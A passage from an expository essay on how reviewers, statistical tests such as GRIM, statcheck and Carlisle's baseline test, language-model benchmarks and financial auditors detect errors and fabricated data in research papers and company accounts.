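People who practise this kind of checking can do far better with the same information. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, spending a median of 23 minutes on each, close to the 20 minutes Cole's readers reported. They and a senior colleague agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 were spotted by only one of the three, 78 by two and 69 by all three, and the senior colleague added the other 33. The average scientist found about 46% of the total, roughly ten times the rate of Cole's readers. The 46% is somewhat too high because the total leaves out any discrepancy that all four missed, and the comparison is inexact because the two studies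 used different articles.

If reviewers each had a 30% chance of finding any given major error, independently of one another, two would find 51% of major errors and five would find 83%. In practice, the gain from adding reviewers is smaller because people tend to notice the same obvious faults.

### Manuscripts before and after review

Experiments with planted errors cannot show whether peer review improves papers in normal practice. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) used items from CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, to compare the first and final versions of 93 trial reports. The reports came from a group of journals that endorse CONSORT and publish every draft along with the reviewers' comments.

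Forty-six manuscripts did not describe how the researchers had generated the random sequence, and peer review fixed this in 11 of them, about a quarter, before publication. Fifty-nine did not explain how the staff enrolling patients were kept from knowing the next assignment, and peer review fixed this in nine.

A reviewer can see that a description is missing, even though only the researchers know what it would have said. Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes to check each report against the list. Reviewers in Schroter's trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, so a lack of time alone is unlikely to explain why the gaps remained. In Hopewell's sample, reviewers commented on the trial design in 31% of manuscripts and mentioned CONSORT in 22%.

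Reviewers did persuade researchers to tone down their conclusions in 27 cases, which improved the papers. In 15 others, they prompted analyses that were not originally planned, and the published papers did not say so, which made the reports less reliable.

However, this design covers only papers that the journals went on to publish, so it misses any faults that led reviewers to recommend rejection. Hopewell and colleagues also did not assess clinical content, because that would have required experts in each disease.

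### Language models looking for known errors

Software could in principle do the checking that reviewers lack the patience for. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called SPOT, which consists of 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the researchers who wrote the papers had acknowledged. Fifty-nine of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Son and colleagues discarded any error that a reader could establish only with outside material such as code, a dataset or another paper, and checked by hand that the rest were identifiable from the paper itself.

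Each model received a paper's full text and images and had to list every error with its location. The table gives results for five of the ten models. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the model found, and *precision* is the share of its flags that matched a known error.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
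| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

At these rates, o3 raised about four flags per paper, and an editor would have had to check about 16 flags to find one known error. Its real precision may be higher, because SPOT counts every flag that isn't on its list of known errors as false. Based on case studies with experts, Son and colleagues consider real errors beyond that list very unlikely. But in Cole's experiment, readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed after studying the same article at length, so it is hard to be sure that any list of errors is complete.

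The models missed different kinds of errors. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and fewer than 5% of the mathematical errors. Using both would have caught more than running either one again. If every error had been equally easy to find, four runs of o3 would have caught more than half of them, but repetition helped less than that.

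Some of the failures had causes other than careless reading. In the case studies, which covered mathematics and materials science, models misunderstood conventions of the field, could not follow calculations that were not written out in full, and lacked specialised knowledge that is probably scarce on the web.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 25% to 33% that human reviewers achieved, because Godlee, Baxt and Schroter planted their errors, whereas SPOT used errors that the people who wrote the papers had missed. All ten models date from April 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

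## Finding false data in summary figures and in the underlying records

One error that Cole's readers missed was a percentage that is impossible for a group of 200 patients. Researchers have turned this kind of arithmetic check into standard tests that anyone can run on a published article without the underlying data.

### Arithmetic on published figures

The simplest check of summary figures is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Suppose 28 people answer a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, and an article reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

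The reader has to understand the scale before drawing that conclusion. If each of the 28 people answered three questions and the researchers averaged all 84 answers, a mean of 5.19 is possible, because a total of 436 produces it.

The test works best on small groups. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean typed at random would fail 72% of the time. With 75 answers, it would fail only 25% of the time, but at least one of six random means would fail about 82% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect anything unless the article gives more decimal places.

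The psychologists who devised GRIM tried it on 260 recent articles in leading journals. Only 71 contained figures they could check, and 36 had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems, and nine research groups sent enough to trace the cause. All nine had made errors. One group's spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, and several groups had misreported how many people they analysed. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, likewise treats an impossible mean as a likely sign of carelessness and only rarely of dishonesty.

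A program called statcheck checks p-values in a similar way. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology articles normally print each p-value beside a test statistic and its degrees of freedom (a number related to sample size), which together determine the p-value. If an article reports a *t* statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < 0.05, the program recalculates p as about 0.07 and flags the mismatch.

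Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that didn't match the statistics reported with it. In one in eight, the mismatch was large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck had a detection rate above 83% and a false alarm rate below 4%, far better than the human reviewers who looked for planted errors.

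But those rates apply to mismatched p-values, which are visible faults. GRIM and statcheck can expose a forger who types false figures straight into a table, but not one who invents 28 complete answers and lets software calculate the results. Those results will pass both tests because the mean is the mean of 28 whole numbers and the p-value follows from the statistics.

### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

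A reviewer of a randomised trial also knows something about how the figures should vary. Most trial reports include a baseline table, which gives each group's averages before treatment for characteristics such as age, height and weight. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, these averages should differ by about as much as chance would produce. John Carlisle, the anaesthetist whose estimates of false data appeared earlier, devised a test to check whether they do.

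Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 people, and height has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The difference between the groups' mean heights has a standard deviation of 2 cm. A difference of 0.2 cm or less would occur in about 8% of trials, so a single close match is unremarkable. Carlisle calculates this probability for every continuous variable in the table. Because published means are rounded, he uses both standard tests and simulation, and keeps the least extreme result.

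He then combines the probabilities into one. The usual method converts each probability into a position on a bell curve, adds the positions and divides by the square root of the number of variables. If ten independent variables all matched as closely as the heights did, the combined probability would be about 4 in a million. In properly randomised trials, the combined value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values very close to one end mean the groups are suspiciously alike, and values close to the other mean they are suspiciously different.

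The test is most convincing when one person has published many trials, because small oddities add up across them. In 2012 Carlisle reported that the baseline figures in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 of the researcher's papers (Klang and Olsson, 2026, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*).

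In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials from six anaesthesia journals and two general medical journals. The analysis covered 72,261 means of 29,789 variables, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. In a list posted by Retraction Watch (2017), 95 trials fell below a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Chance alone would produce about one at most.

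Those 95 trials need not be fraudulent, because the calculation assumes that the variables are independent. Tall people tend to be heavy, so two groups with similar heights will probably have similar weights, and counting both as separate coincidences makes the table look stranger than it is. If the positions on the bell curve in the example with ten close matches had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the combined probability would rise from 4 in a million to about 3 in 100.

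To measure how much this might matter in practice, Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials from all areas of medicine that entered PubMed in February 2022. They counted a trial as extreme if its combined value lay within 0.05 of either end, which should happen in 10% of trials, but 26.2% were extreme. The share fell to 17.1% when they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the variables in each trial. It fell to 9.2%, about what chance would produce, when they assumed a correlation of 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the variables are so strongly correlated, so correlation probably explains only some of the excess.

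Mislabelled figures cause false alarms too. A standard error measures the uncertainty of a mean, and in a group of 50 it is about one-seventh of the standard deviation. If researchers mislabel one as the other, an ordinary difference between groups can look enormous, or an ordinary match can look too close. Klang and Olsson found that such mix-ups could explain 32 of their 149 extreme trials.

The effects of rounding and skewed data, two problems raised by critics of Carlisle's screening method, are less clear. Piraino (2017) reanalysed Carlisle's screening and ran simulations in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*. Klang and Olsson cite simulation studies in which rounding distorted the expected distribution of p-values but skewed data made little difference. In their own sample, trials that reported more decimal places did not differ significantly from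 those that reported fewer.

An extreme value can also result from a real fault that isn't fraud. The New England Journal of Medicine used the test to decide which of its trials to investigate, with a threshold of 0.01. One of them was PREDIMED, a nutrition trial whose combined value was below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the report, and the researchers published a corrected one. Carlisle attributed every case of false data he had previously detected to deceit, except PREDIMED.

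### Trials with and without patient data

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle examined 526 trials that Anaesthesia received between February 2017 and March 2020. He read every manuscript, ran the baseline test and compared each trial with its protocol and with other papers by the same researchers. For 153 trials, he also had a spreadsheet of individual patient data.

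Carlisle counted data as false if, for example, they were copied, impossible or wrongly calculated, whether or not he thought anyone had lied. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted the trial after publication.

| Carlisle's verdict | 153 trials with patient data | 373 trials without |
|---|---|---|
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Zombie | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

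The three zombies he identified without patient data all had visible faults. One manuscript gave 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 participants, and all 32 counts were even, as they would be if someone had doubled the results of a smaller trial. In another, 21 of the 23 p-values were wrong, some by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper.

The baseline test did little to identify false data. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data had a combined value below 0.01, a detection rate of 16%. So did 13 of the other 453 trials, a false alarm rate of about 3%. Passing the test therefore only lowered the chance that Carlisle judged a trial's data false from 14% to 12%. Even the 16% detection rate is probably too high, because in the first two years a low value was his main reason for asking to see a trial's data, so he was more likely to find false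 data in the trials that failed.

Levayer and colleagues analysed the baseline figures of 167 spine surgery trials, found no sign of systematic fraud and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. The comment *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* warns against inferring either the presence or the absence of fraud from this kind of analysis. Carlisle's results support that warning, since 84% of the trials in which he found false data would have passed a check of their baseline figures.

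### What the rows reveal

A typical paper in Carlisle's sample gave means and standard deviations for five baseline variables in two groups. The median spreadsheet had 89 rows and 49 columns, with about 4,500 cells. Carlisle says he could rarely tell whether a single value was true or false in either the papers or the spreadsheets, but the spreadsheets contained many more patterns to check.

He coloured the cells by value so that repeats stood out, and plotted each column's values in the order the researchers had supplied them. He counted final digits. In some columns, he deleted everything before the decimal point to see whether the remaining digits repeated, which could reveal that someone had copied a column and changed only the whole numbers. When a sequence in one group resembled a sequence in another, he shuffled the values thousands of times to see how often chance would produce a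 match that close.

Copied data is almost impossible to detect from a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose a researcher has real measurements from 40 patients in each group and duplicates every row to make 80. The means don't change, and the standard deviations fall by less than 1%. But the larger sample makes the same difference between groups look more reliable, so a non-significant p-value of 0.14 would become a significant one of about 0.03. Every figure in the manuscript would still pass GRIM and statcheck, but anyone who sorted the rows of the underlying data would see that each patient appeared twice.

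Carlisle found many copied segments in the spreadsheet of one trial in his sample, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another case, the same researchers submitted three trials whose spreadsheets shared some participants, with details such as age or weight altered. Carlisle noticed this only when he looked at the three files together while writing his paper, so even the complete records of one trial would not have been enough to detect it.

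### How trials came to have patient data

The gap between 44% and 2% is too large to be due to chance, but Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to examine more closely. Until March 2019, he asked for patient data only when a trial made him suspicious, for example because of an incredible result, text copied from another paper or a history of false data from the same researchers. He obtained 16 spreadsheets from 314 trials in this period. Afterwards, the journal routinely asked for data from the countries that submitted the most trials (Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). According to *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024), it also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted. Carlisle obtained 137 spreadsheets from the 212 trials in this second period.

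Suspicion about individual manuscripts therefore explains few of the requests. Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 spreadsheets (50%) from the first period and 59 of the 137 (43%) from the second. These rates are so similar that his initial suspicions seem to have added little to his ability to find false data, though 16 trials are too few to be sure.

The choice of countries could still account for part of the gap. If trials from the seven countries contained more false data than trials from elsewhere, Carlisle would have found more in the group with spreadsheets even if the spreadsheets had not helped him. His counts by country allow a fairer comparison of trials from the same country before and after the journal began routinely asking for data.

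| Country | False data found before March 2019 | False data found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 (9%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 (3%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| India | 1 of 27 (4%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Japan | 0 of 19 (0%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 (20%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| All five | 12 of 179 (7%) | 44 of 115 (38%) |

The rate rose in all five countries, and nearly sixfold overall. This table includes every trial from each country, with or without a spreadsheet, so Carlisle's choice of which trials to investigate cannot have produced the rise. Researchers in five countries are also unlikely to have all begun submitting far more false data in the same spring. The sixfold rise is a better estimate of how much access helps than the 27-fold gap between the original groups, though it may be somewhat low because Carlisle had a few spreadsheets before the change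 and lacked some after it.

However, Carlisle was the only judge, he knew who had written each trial and where, and he probably got better at spotting false data with practice. He concedes that he would have called some trials viable if other researchers had submitted them, and wonders whether his expectations about China and Egypt reinforced themselves. In an editorial published with the study, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) points out that nobody measured whether a second judge would have agreed with Carlisle, and that some of the odd patterns may have been due to chance.

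Carlisle also spent more time on trials that came with data. He told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on average on each trial with a spreadsheet, and more than 24 hours on one of them. The extra time may explain some of the additional false data he found. But spending longer on a manuscript would not have revealed copied rows, because the manuscript did not include them.

The study can't show how often Carlisle detected false data from manuscripts alone, because it had no independent record of which trials contained false data. If 44% of the 373 trials without spreadsheets did (about 164 trials), he caught 4% of them, but if 10% did, he caught 16%. His false alarm rate is equally uncertain for trials with and without spreadsheets, because few of the researchers he suspected confirmed that he was right.

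### The same trials before and after the data arrived

A cleaner experiment would have recorded Carlisle's verdict on each manuscript before and after he saw the data. He did not report verdicts in this form, but one trial allows a similar comparison. Anaesthesia provisionally accepted it in September 2018 without asking for patient data. Carlisle edited it through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019. Later that month, the journal asked for the data. Carlisle had not detected the fault while editing the manuscript, but he found the copied segments in the data, the spreadsheet with 536 rows.

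Bramley and colleagues went back to 209 of the trials submitted after March 2019 and classified the reasons for Carlisle's concerns. They call 35 of these trials "problematic", their term for zombies. All 35 had patient data, and 33 had false values in that data. In 14 of the 35, the false values were the only problem anyone had found. Carlisle would presumably have passed those 14 trials if he had seen only the manuscripts.

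Bramley and colleagues also looked for features of the manuscripts that could have given the problematic trials away.

| Feature of the submission | 35 problematic trials | 174 other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in advance | 94% | 93% |
| Main outcome matched the registration | 69% | 82% |
| Significant main result | 57% | 65% |
| Conducted at a single centre | 100% | 97% |
| Median number of authors | 5 | 7 |
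| Median days from end of recruitment to submission | 149 | 309 |
| Data offered openly or on request | 29% | 14% |

The problematic trials had fewer authors and reached the journal sooner, but they overlapped too much with the other trials on these features for an editor to tell them apart. Promises to share data were twice as common among the problematic trials, so they were no reassurance either. Nobody had patient data for 71 of the 174 other trials, so some of those may also have been problematic, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

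A standard quality assessment did no better. One of the researchers rated the trials with Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, which people who compile medical evidence use to judge how well a trial was designed and conducted. Without knowing how serious Carlisle had considered each trial's faults, the researcher rated 34% of the problematic trials as high-risk, compared with 44% of those with milder faults. This makes sense if the assessor relies on a trial report's description of its methods, because someone who invents a trial can also invent good methods for it.

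Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 he had called zombies. Anaesthesia published three of the 24, two of them after the researchers had corrected what the editors considered minor, honest errors. Other journals published the remaining 21, though the researchers may have corrected some of those trials too.

Carlisle sometimes missed problems even when he had the data. One spreadsheet repeated sequences of numbers within a single treatment group, but he didn't notice until the fourth revision of the paper. The researchers then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Carlisle also sometimes found false data when he opened a file for the second or third time. Some of the faults he missed were therefore visible in the spreadsheets, and he overlooked them just as ordinary reviewers overlook errors in manuscripts.

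### Asking for the data

A journal can use these methods only if researchers share their data files. Bramley found that most will if the journal asks before publication. Of 68 groups that received Anaesthesia's emailed request, 59 supplied patient data, although only 14 had said in their manuscripts that data were available. Of the other nine, one cited ethical concerns, another would send data only if the journal accepted its paper, and a third withdrew its submission. The psychologists who tested GRIM had much less success when they requested data from researchers whose work was already published, perhaps because those researchers had nothing to gain by replying.

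Six of the 68 groups told the journal that they had found errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request but before anyone had examined their data, presumably because the prospect of scrutiny had made them check. A request may also discourage some people from submitting false data, but a journal can't count how many submissions it prevents this way.

Bramley did not check whether the files reproduced the published results. Reviewers can examine such files systematically with the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool, which includes the same kind of questions about a trial as Kirkham's INSPECT-SR checklist and adds checks on the rows of data. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, an analysis of fertility trials that used the tool, describes 13 items about the study as a whole and 18 about the patient data.

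The items about patient data cover, among other things, repeated patterns, the order in which patients joined each group and the correlations between variables. Correlations are useful because someone who invents data one column at a time may produce believable heights and believable weights, but pair them so that tall people are no heavier than short ones.

### Forged rows

Ioannidis thinks Carlisle mostly caught careless forgers. Copying a block of rows down a spreadsheet is an easy way to invent patients, but it is also easy to detect, and more careful forgers may leave no such obvious signs. He therefore suspects that 44% is too low for the trials Carlisle examined closely, and warns that a clean spreadsheet doesn't show that a trial is sound. Countries with few detected cases may have more skilful forgers.

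Ioannidis also extrapolated from the seven countries to international trial registries and estimated that almost 90,000 registered trials have false data. The support for this estimate is much weaker than the evidence that patient data help reviewers. It depends on submissions to one anaesthesia journal being typical of all medicine, and its 100% rate for Egypt comes from seven trials. Even if the true rate were 80%, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all seven contained false data.

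Software makes careful forgery easier. A short program can draw heights and weights with a realistic correlation, assign patients to groups at random and add a treatment effect of any size. Such data contain no copied blocks, and their final digits can follow any pattern the forger chooses. Language models can write such programs on request, so a forger no longer needs to know statistics or programming. Carlisle's trials date from before these models were widely available, so a journal that repeated his study today might find fewer false trials even if researchers submitted just as many.

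A forger with such a program still has to know the details of real data, such as how ward staff round pulse readings, how often patients miss appointments and which days a clinic is closed. Reviewers who know the setting may notice mistakes in these details. But a forger can copy them from a genuine dataset, and once the forged rows match real ones closely enough, seeing the rows no longer helps reviewers detect the fraud.

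Ioannidis notes that even a spreadsheet of genuine data is the last of many versions, and it leaves out most of how a trial was run. Journals have no power to inspect hospitals, so they depend on the researchers' employers and regulators to investigate. Carlisle writes that Anaesthesia's editors spent many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators abroad. The journal asked the institution behind the trial with 536 rows to investigate, and was still waiting for the result more than a year later.

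## How financial auditors detect fraud when the audited company supplies the evidence

A company's external auditor is an accountant from an independent firm who examines the company's financial statements each year. Researchers can refuse a journal's request for data, whereas the law in most countries entitles auditors to see the ledgers, contracts and invoices behind the statements. But the company's own staff keep those records, find them when the auditor asks, and explain what they mean, and in a fraud some of the same staff may have forged them.

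### What an audit promises

An audit ends in an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning falsehoods or errors large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. A clean opinion doesn't rule out theft. In its revised fraud standard, ISA 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the IAASB requires auditors to seek "reasonable assurance", which it describes as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. It accepts that even a properly conducted audit will miss some material frauds, but adds that this doesn't justify accepting unpersuasive evidence.

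The standard requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue. They must test journal entries, the individual postings in the ledger, including those made at the end of the reporting period. They must compare management's past estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, with what happened later. They must make some of their tests unpredictable and design tests that don't favour evidence supporting management. Before finishing, according to a fact sheet from the IAASB, they must consider whether they have enough evidence about the fraud risks they identified.

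These rules apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK regulator, has set the same date for its own version, *ISA (UK) 240*. Audits of 2026 calendar-year accounts therefore generally follow the older versions.

Under the older wording on forged documents, which appears in the Australian standard from the AUASB, an auditor "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless there is reason to doubt them. The revised standard drops that sentence, but the IAASB still doesn't require auditors to use procedures designed to find forgeries. They have to investigate only if something makes them suspicious, such as invoice numbers out of sequence, an unfamiliar font, or a file edited after its supposed completion date, and a careful forger can avoid all three. According to an older text in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and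 Assurance Standards and Guidance*, audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and auditors are not trained as experts in it.

### The chance of drawing a false entry

Auditors usually can't check every transaction, so they check a sample. Suppose a ledger has *N* entries, of which *k* are false, and the auditor draws *n* at random. If C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* entries from *N*, then C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those samples contain no false entry. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

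1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

With 1,000 entries, the formula gives these results.

| False entries among 1,000 | Chance with 60 drawn | Chance with 300 drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 27% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

An auditor would have to examine 450 of 1,000 entries to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of five false ones. Fraudsters who need to inflate revenue by a given amount are therefore better off inventing a few large sales than many small ones.

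Auditors can counter this by giving each dollar of revenue, rather than each entry, the same chance of selection. A fraud large enough to distort the accounts is then likely to appear in the sample. If the five false sales make up 5% of revenue, for example, 60 draws will include at least one about 95% of the time.

But managers who can guess where the auditor will look can put the false entries elsewhere. Suppose the auditor regards half of the 1,000 entries as high-risk and draws 50 from that half and 10 from the other. If there were five false entries, the auditor would have a 41% chance of drawing at least one if they were all in the high-risk half, but a 10% chance if they were all in the low-risk half.

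*Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* tested how auditors divided their resources among several accounts in a game. Without prompting, they concentrated on the accounts that looked risky. When they were prompted to think about what managers would expect them to do and how managers would respond, they used more resources and put almost all of the increase into accounts that looked safe. The result doesn't show how many more frauds auditors would find in practice.

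Sampling from the ledger also can't reveal a transaction that managers never recorded, such as a hidden loan, however large the sample. To find the loan, the auditor has to start from a source outside the ledger, such as a list of debts from the company's bank.

### What a forged document does to a correct draw

Picking a false entry to check helps only if the auditor recognises it as false. To check a sale, the auditor might ask for the customer's order, the delivery note and the invoice. An employee who invented the sale can forge all three, and if they agree with one another, the auditor will accept the entry.

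Suppose the auditor recognises one forgery in ten. With five false entries among 1,000 and a sample of 60, the chance of catching at least one is 3%, compared with 27% if the auditor recognised every forgery. Checking all 1,000 entries would raise the 3% only to 41%. If the auditor can't recognise any of the forgeries, even a complete check will miss them, and finding them would require evidence from outside the company's records.

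The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive, because an auditor who gets the same answer from a sales manager, a warehouse clerk and a customer will reasonably believe it. Customers and suppliers may also be part of the scheme. One remedy the IAASB lists for a suspicious document is to confirm it directly with the third party it supposedly came from. This takes the company out of the exchange if the auditor finds the third party's address independently and the third party is honest.

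### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the largest regular survey of how frauds come to light. Its latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports that 43% of these frauds came to light after a tip. According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as the next most common method, audits by the company's own internal auditors. Employees supplied 55% of the tips.

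External auditors uncovered 3% of cases in the 2024 edition, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms. Tips again accounted for 43%, internal audit for 14% and management for 13%.

People who tip off a company about fraud usually have context that an auditor lacks. For example, a warehouse worker can know that a pallet never left the building without having to infer it from a delivery note.

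Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reports that auditors detect 3% of all corporate frauds. The ACFE's figures don't support a claim about all frauds, because they cover only those that somebody discovered and an ACFE member investigated. Most of those cases also aren't the kind of fraud an external audit looks for. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the 2026 edition by the accounting firm Porte Brown, reports that 90% of cases involved theft of the organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. Only 6% involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million. Even if external auditors had uncovered half of the false-statement cases and none of the thefts, they would have detected only 3% of all cases.

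The survey also misses frauds that an audit can stop or deter without producing a case. If an auditor insists that a company correct inflated revenue before publication, no false accounts appear and perhaps nobody calls in a fraud examiner. A manager may also decide against fraud because an auditor is coming.

There is better evidence for large companies. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%. The auditors' share was about three times as high as in the ACFE's cases, but this study also covered only frauds that somebody had exposed.

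The same three economists later estimated how many frauds go undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old frauds, as did journalists and regulators. The share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection rate. If Andersen's former clients had committed fraud as often as other companies but were caught more often, the difference would reflect a higher detection rate.

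"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" found that the fraud detection rate in normal times was only about a third of the rate under the heightened scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after the firm collapsed. Even if that scrutiny caught every fraud, at most about a third come to light in normal times. About 3% of large US companies are caught in a typical year, so about 10% or more are probably committing fraud. This estimate uses a loose definition of fraud that includes alleged misconduct. It also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they were more dishonest, the normal detection rate could be higher than a third.

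### Experiments with auditors

In an experiment published in 2001, Paul Johnson, Stefano Grazioli, Karim Jamal and Glen Berryman gave 24 partners from international accounting firms four cases to review. The cases described real companies that had committed fraud, but the partners did not know this. Many partners missed the manipulations, although a few consistently detected them.

An individual auditor rarely meets a fraud at work, so Johnson and colleagues doubted that the successful partners had learned from previous frauds. They suggested that these partners used habits learned from deception in everyday life. The general approach, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to predict what people will do from what they want and believe. An auditor who takes this stance asks whether the accounting rules permit an odd figure, and also what managers would gain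 if it were false. But all four companies were fraudulent, so a partner who distrusted everyone would also have succeeded consistently.

Auditors can detect fraud more accurately when told what to look for. In an experiment described by the University of Illinois, veteran auditors reviewed chief executives' answers to analysts' questions and judged whether the companies' financial results were fraudulent. They were right 43% of the time. When the researchers told them to look for signs of negative emotion, accuracy rose to 70%. The instruction contained no information about any particular company, so the auditors must have had usable evidence that they were ignoring.

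A 2025 study by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Joseph Brazel and Justin Leiby tested what happens when the auditor's own software finds the warning sign. Auditors increasingly use data analytic tests, programs that compare a company's sales with data such as industry trends, and often leave these tests to their successors when they change jobs. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 173 audit practitioners worked through a scenario in which such a test showed that most of a company's sales figures made sense but one section did not.

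| Origin of the test in the scenario | Share who sought more work on the warning sign |
|---|---|
| The participant had developed it | 54% |
| The participant had inherited it | 26% |
| The participant had inherited it with a memo on its development | 34% |

The warning sign was equally visible to all three groups, but they differed in their relationship to the test and in how much of its history they knew. If each group had about 58 people, the gap between 54% and 26% is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between 34% and 26% could be due to chance, so the benefit of the memo is less certain than the harm of inheriting a test. Even among people who had developed the test, almost half did not follow up.

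### Wirecard's bank balances and Madoff's returns

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold large sums in trust accounts at Asian banks, and the audit firm EY approved its financial statements for years. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard said it held there. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. By 2020, Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, at two banks in the Philippines. That June, both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that documents supporting the balances were false. EY refused to sign off on the financial statements, and within days Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

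A bank balance is one of the easiest claims in a set of accounts to check, because it is a single number that the bank can confirm independently. Checking Wirecard's balances required no expertise in payments, and more expertise would not have made the documents from Wirecard and its trustee reliable. An honest reply from the bank was better evidence than any number of documents from people who could forge them.

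Harry Markopolos had no inside records when he concluded that Bernard Madoff was a fraud. Markopolos worked for an investment firm, and around 2000 his employer asked him to copy the strategy behind Madoff's steady profits. Madoff said he bought shares in large US companies, bought options that limited his losses if the market fell, and paid for them by selling options that limited his gains if it rose. This strategy should smooth returns, but they should still partly follow the market. One fund that invested with Madoff reported only 7 losing months out of 174.

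Markopolos also estimated how many options Madoff would need to protect the billions of dollars he managed, and found that the exchange where Madoff supposedly traded did not have enough. This made Madoff's account of his profits untenable. The comparison relied on public facts about the options market, not just Madoff's published returns, and Markopolos needed domain knowledge to see which outside facts mattered.

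In a 2005 submission to the SEC, Markopolos offered two explanations of how Madoff was cheating. Madoff might be trading illegally ahead of his customers' orders, or, more likely, he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays old investors with new investors' money. Somebody had to find out whether the trades had taken place to determine which explanation was right.

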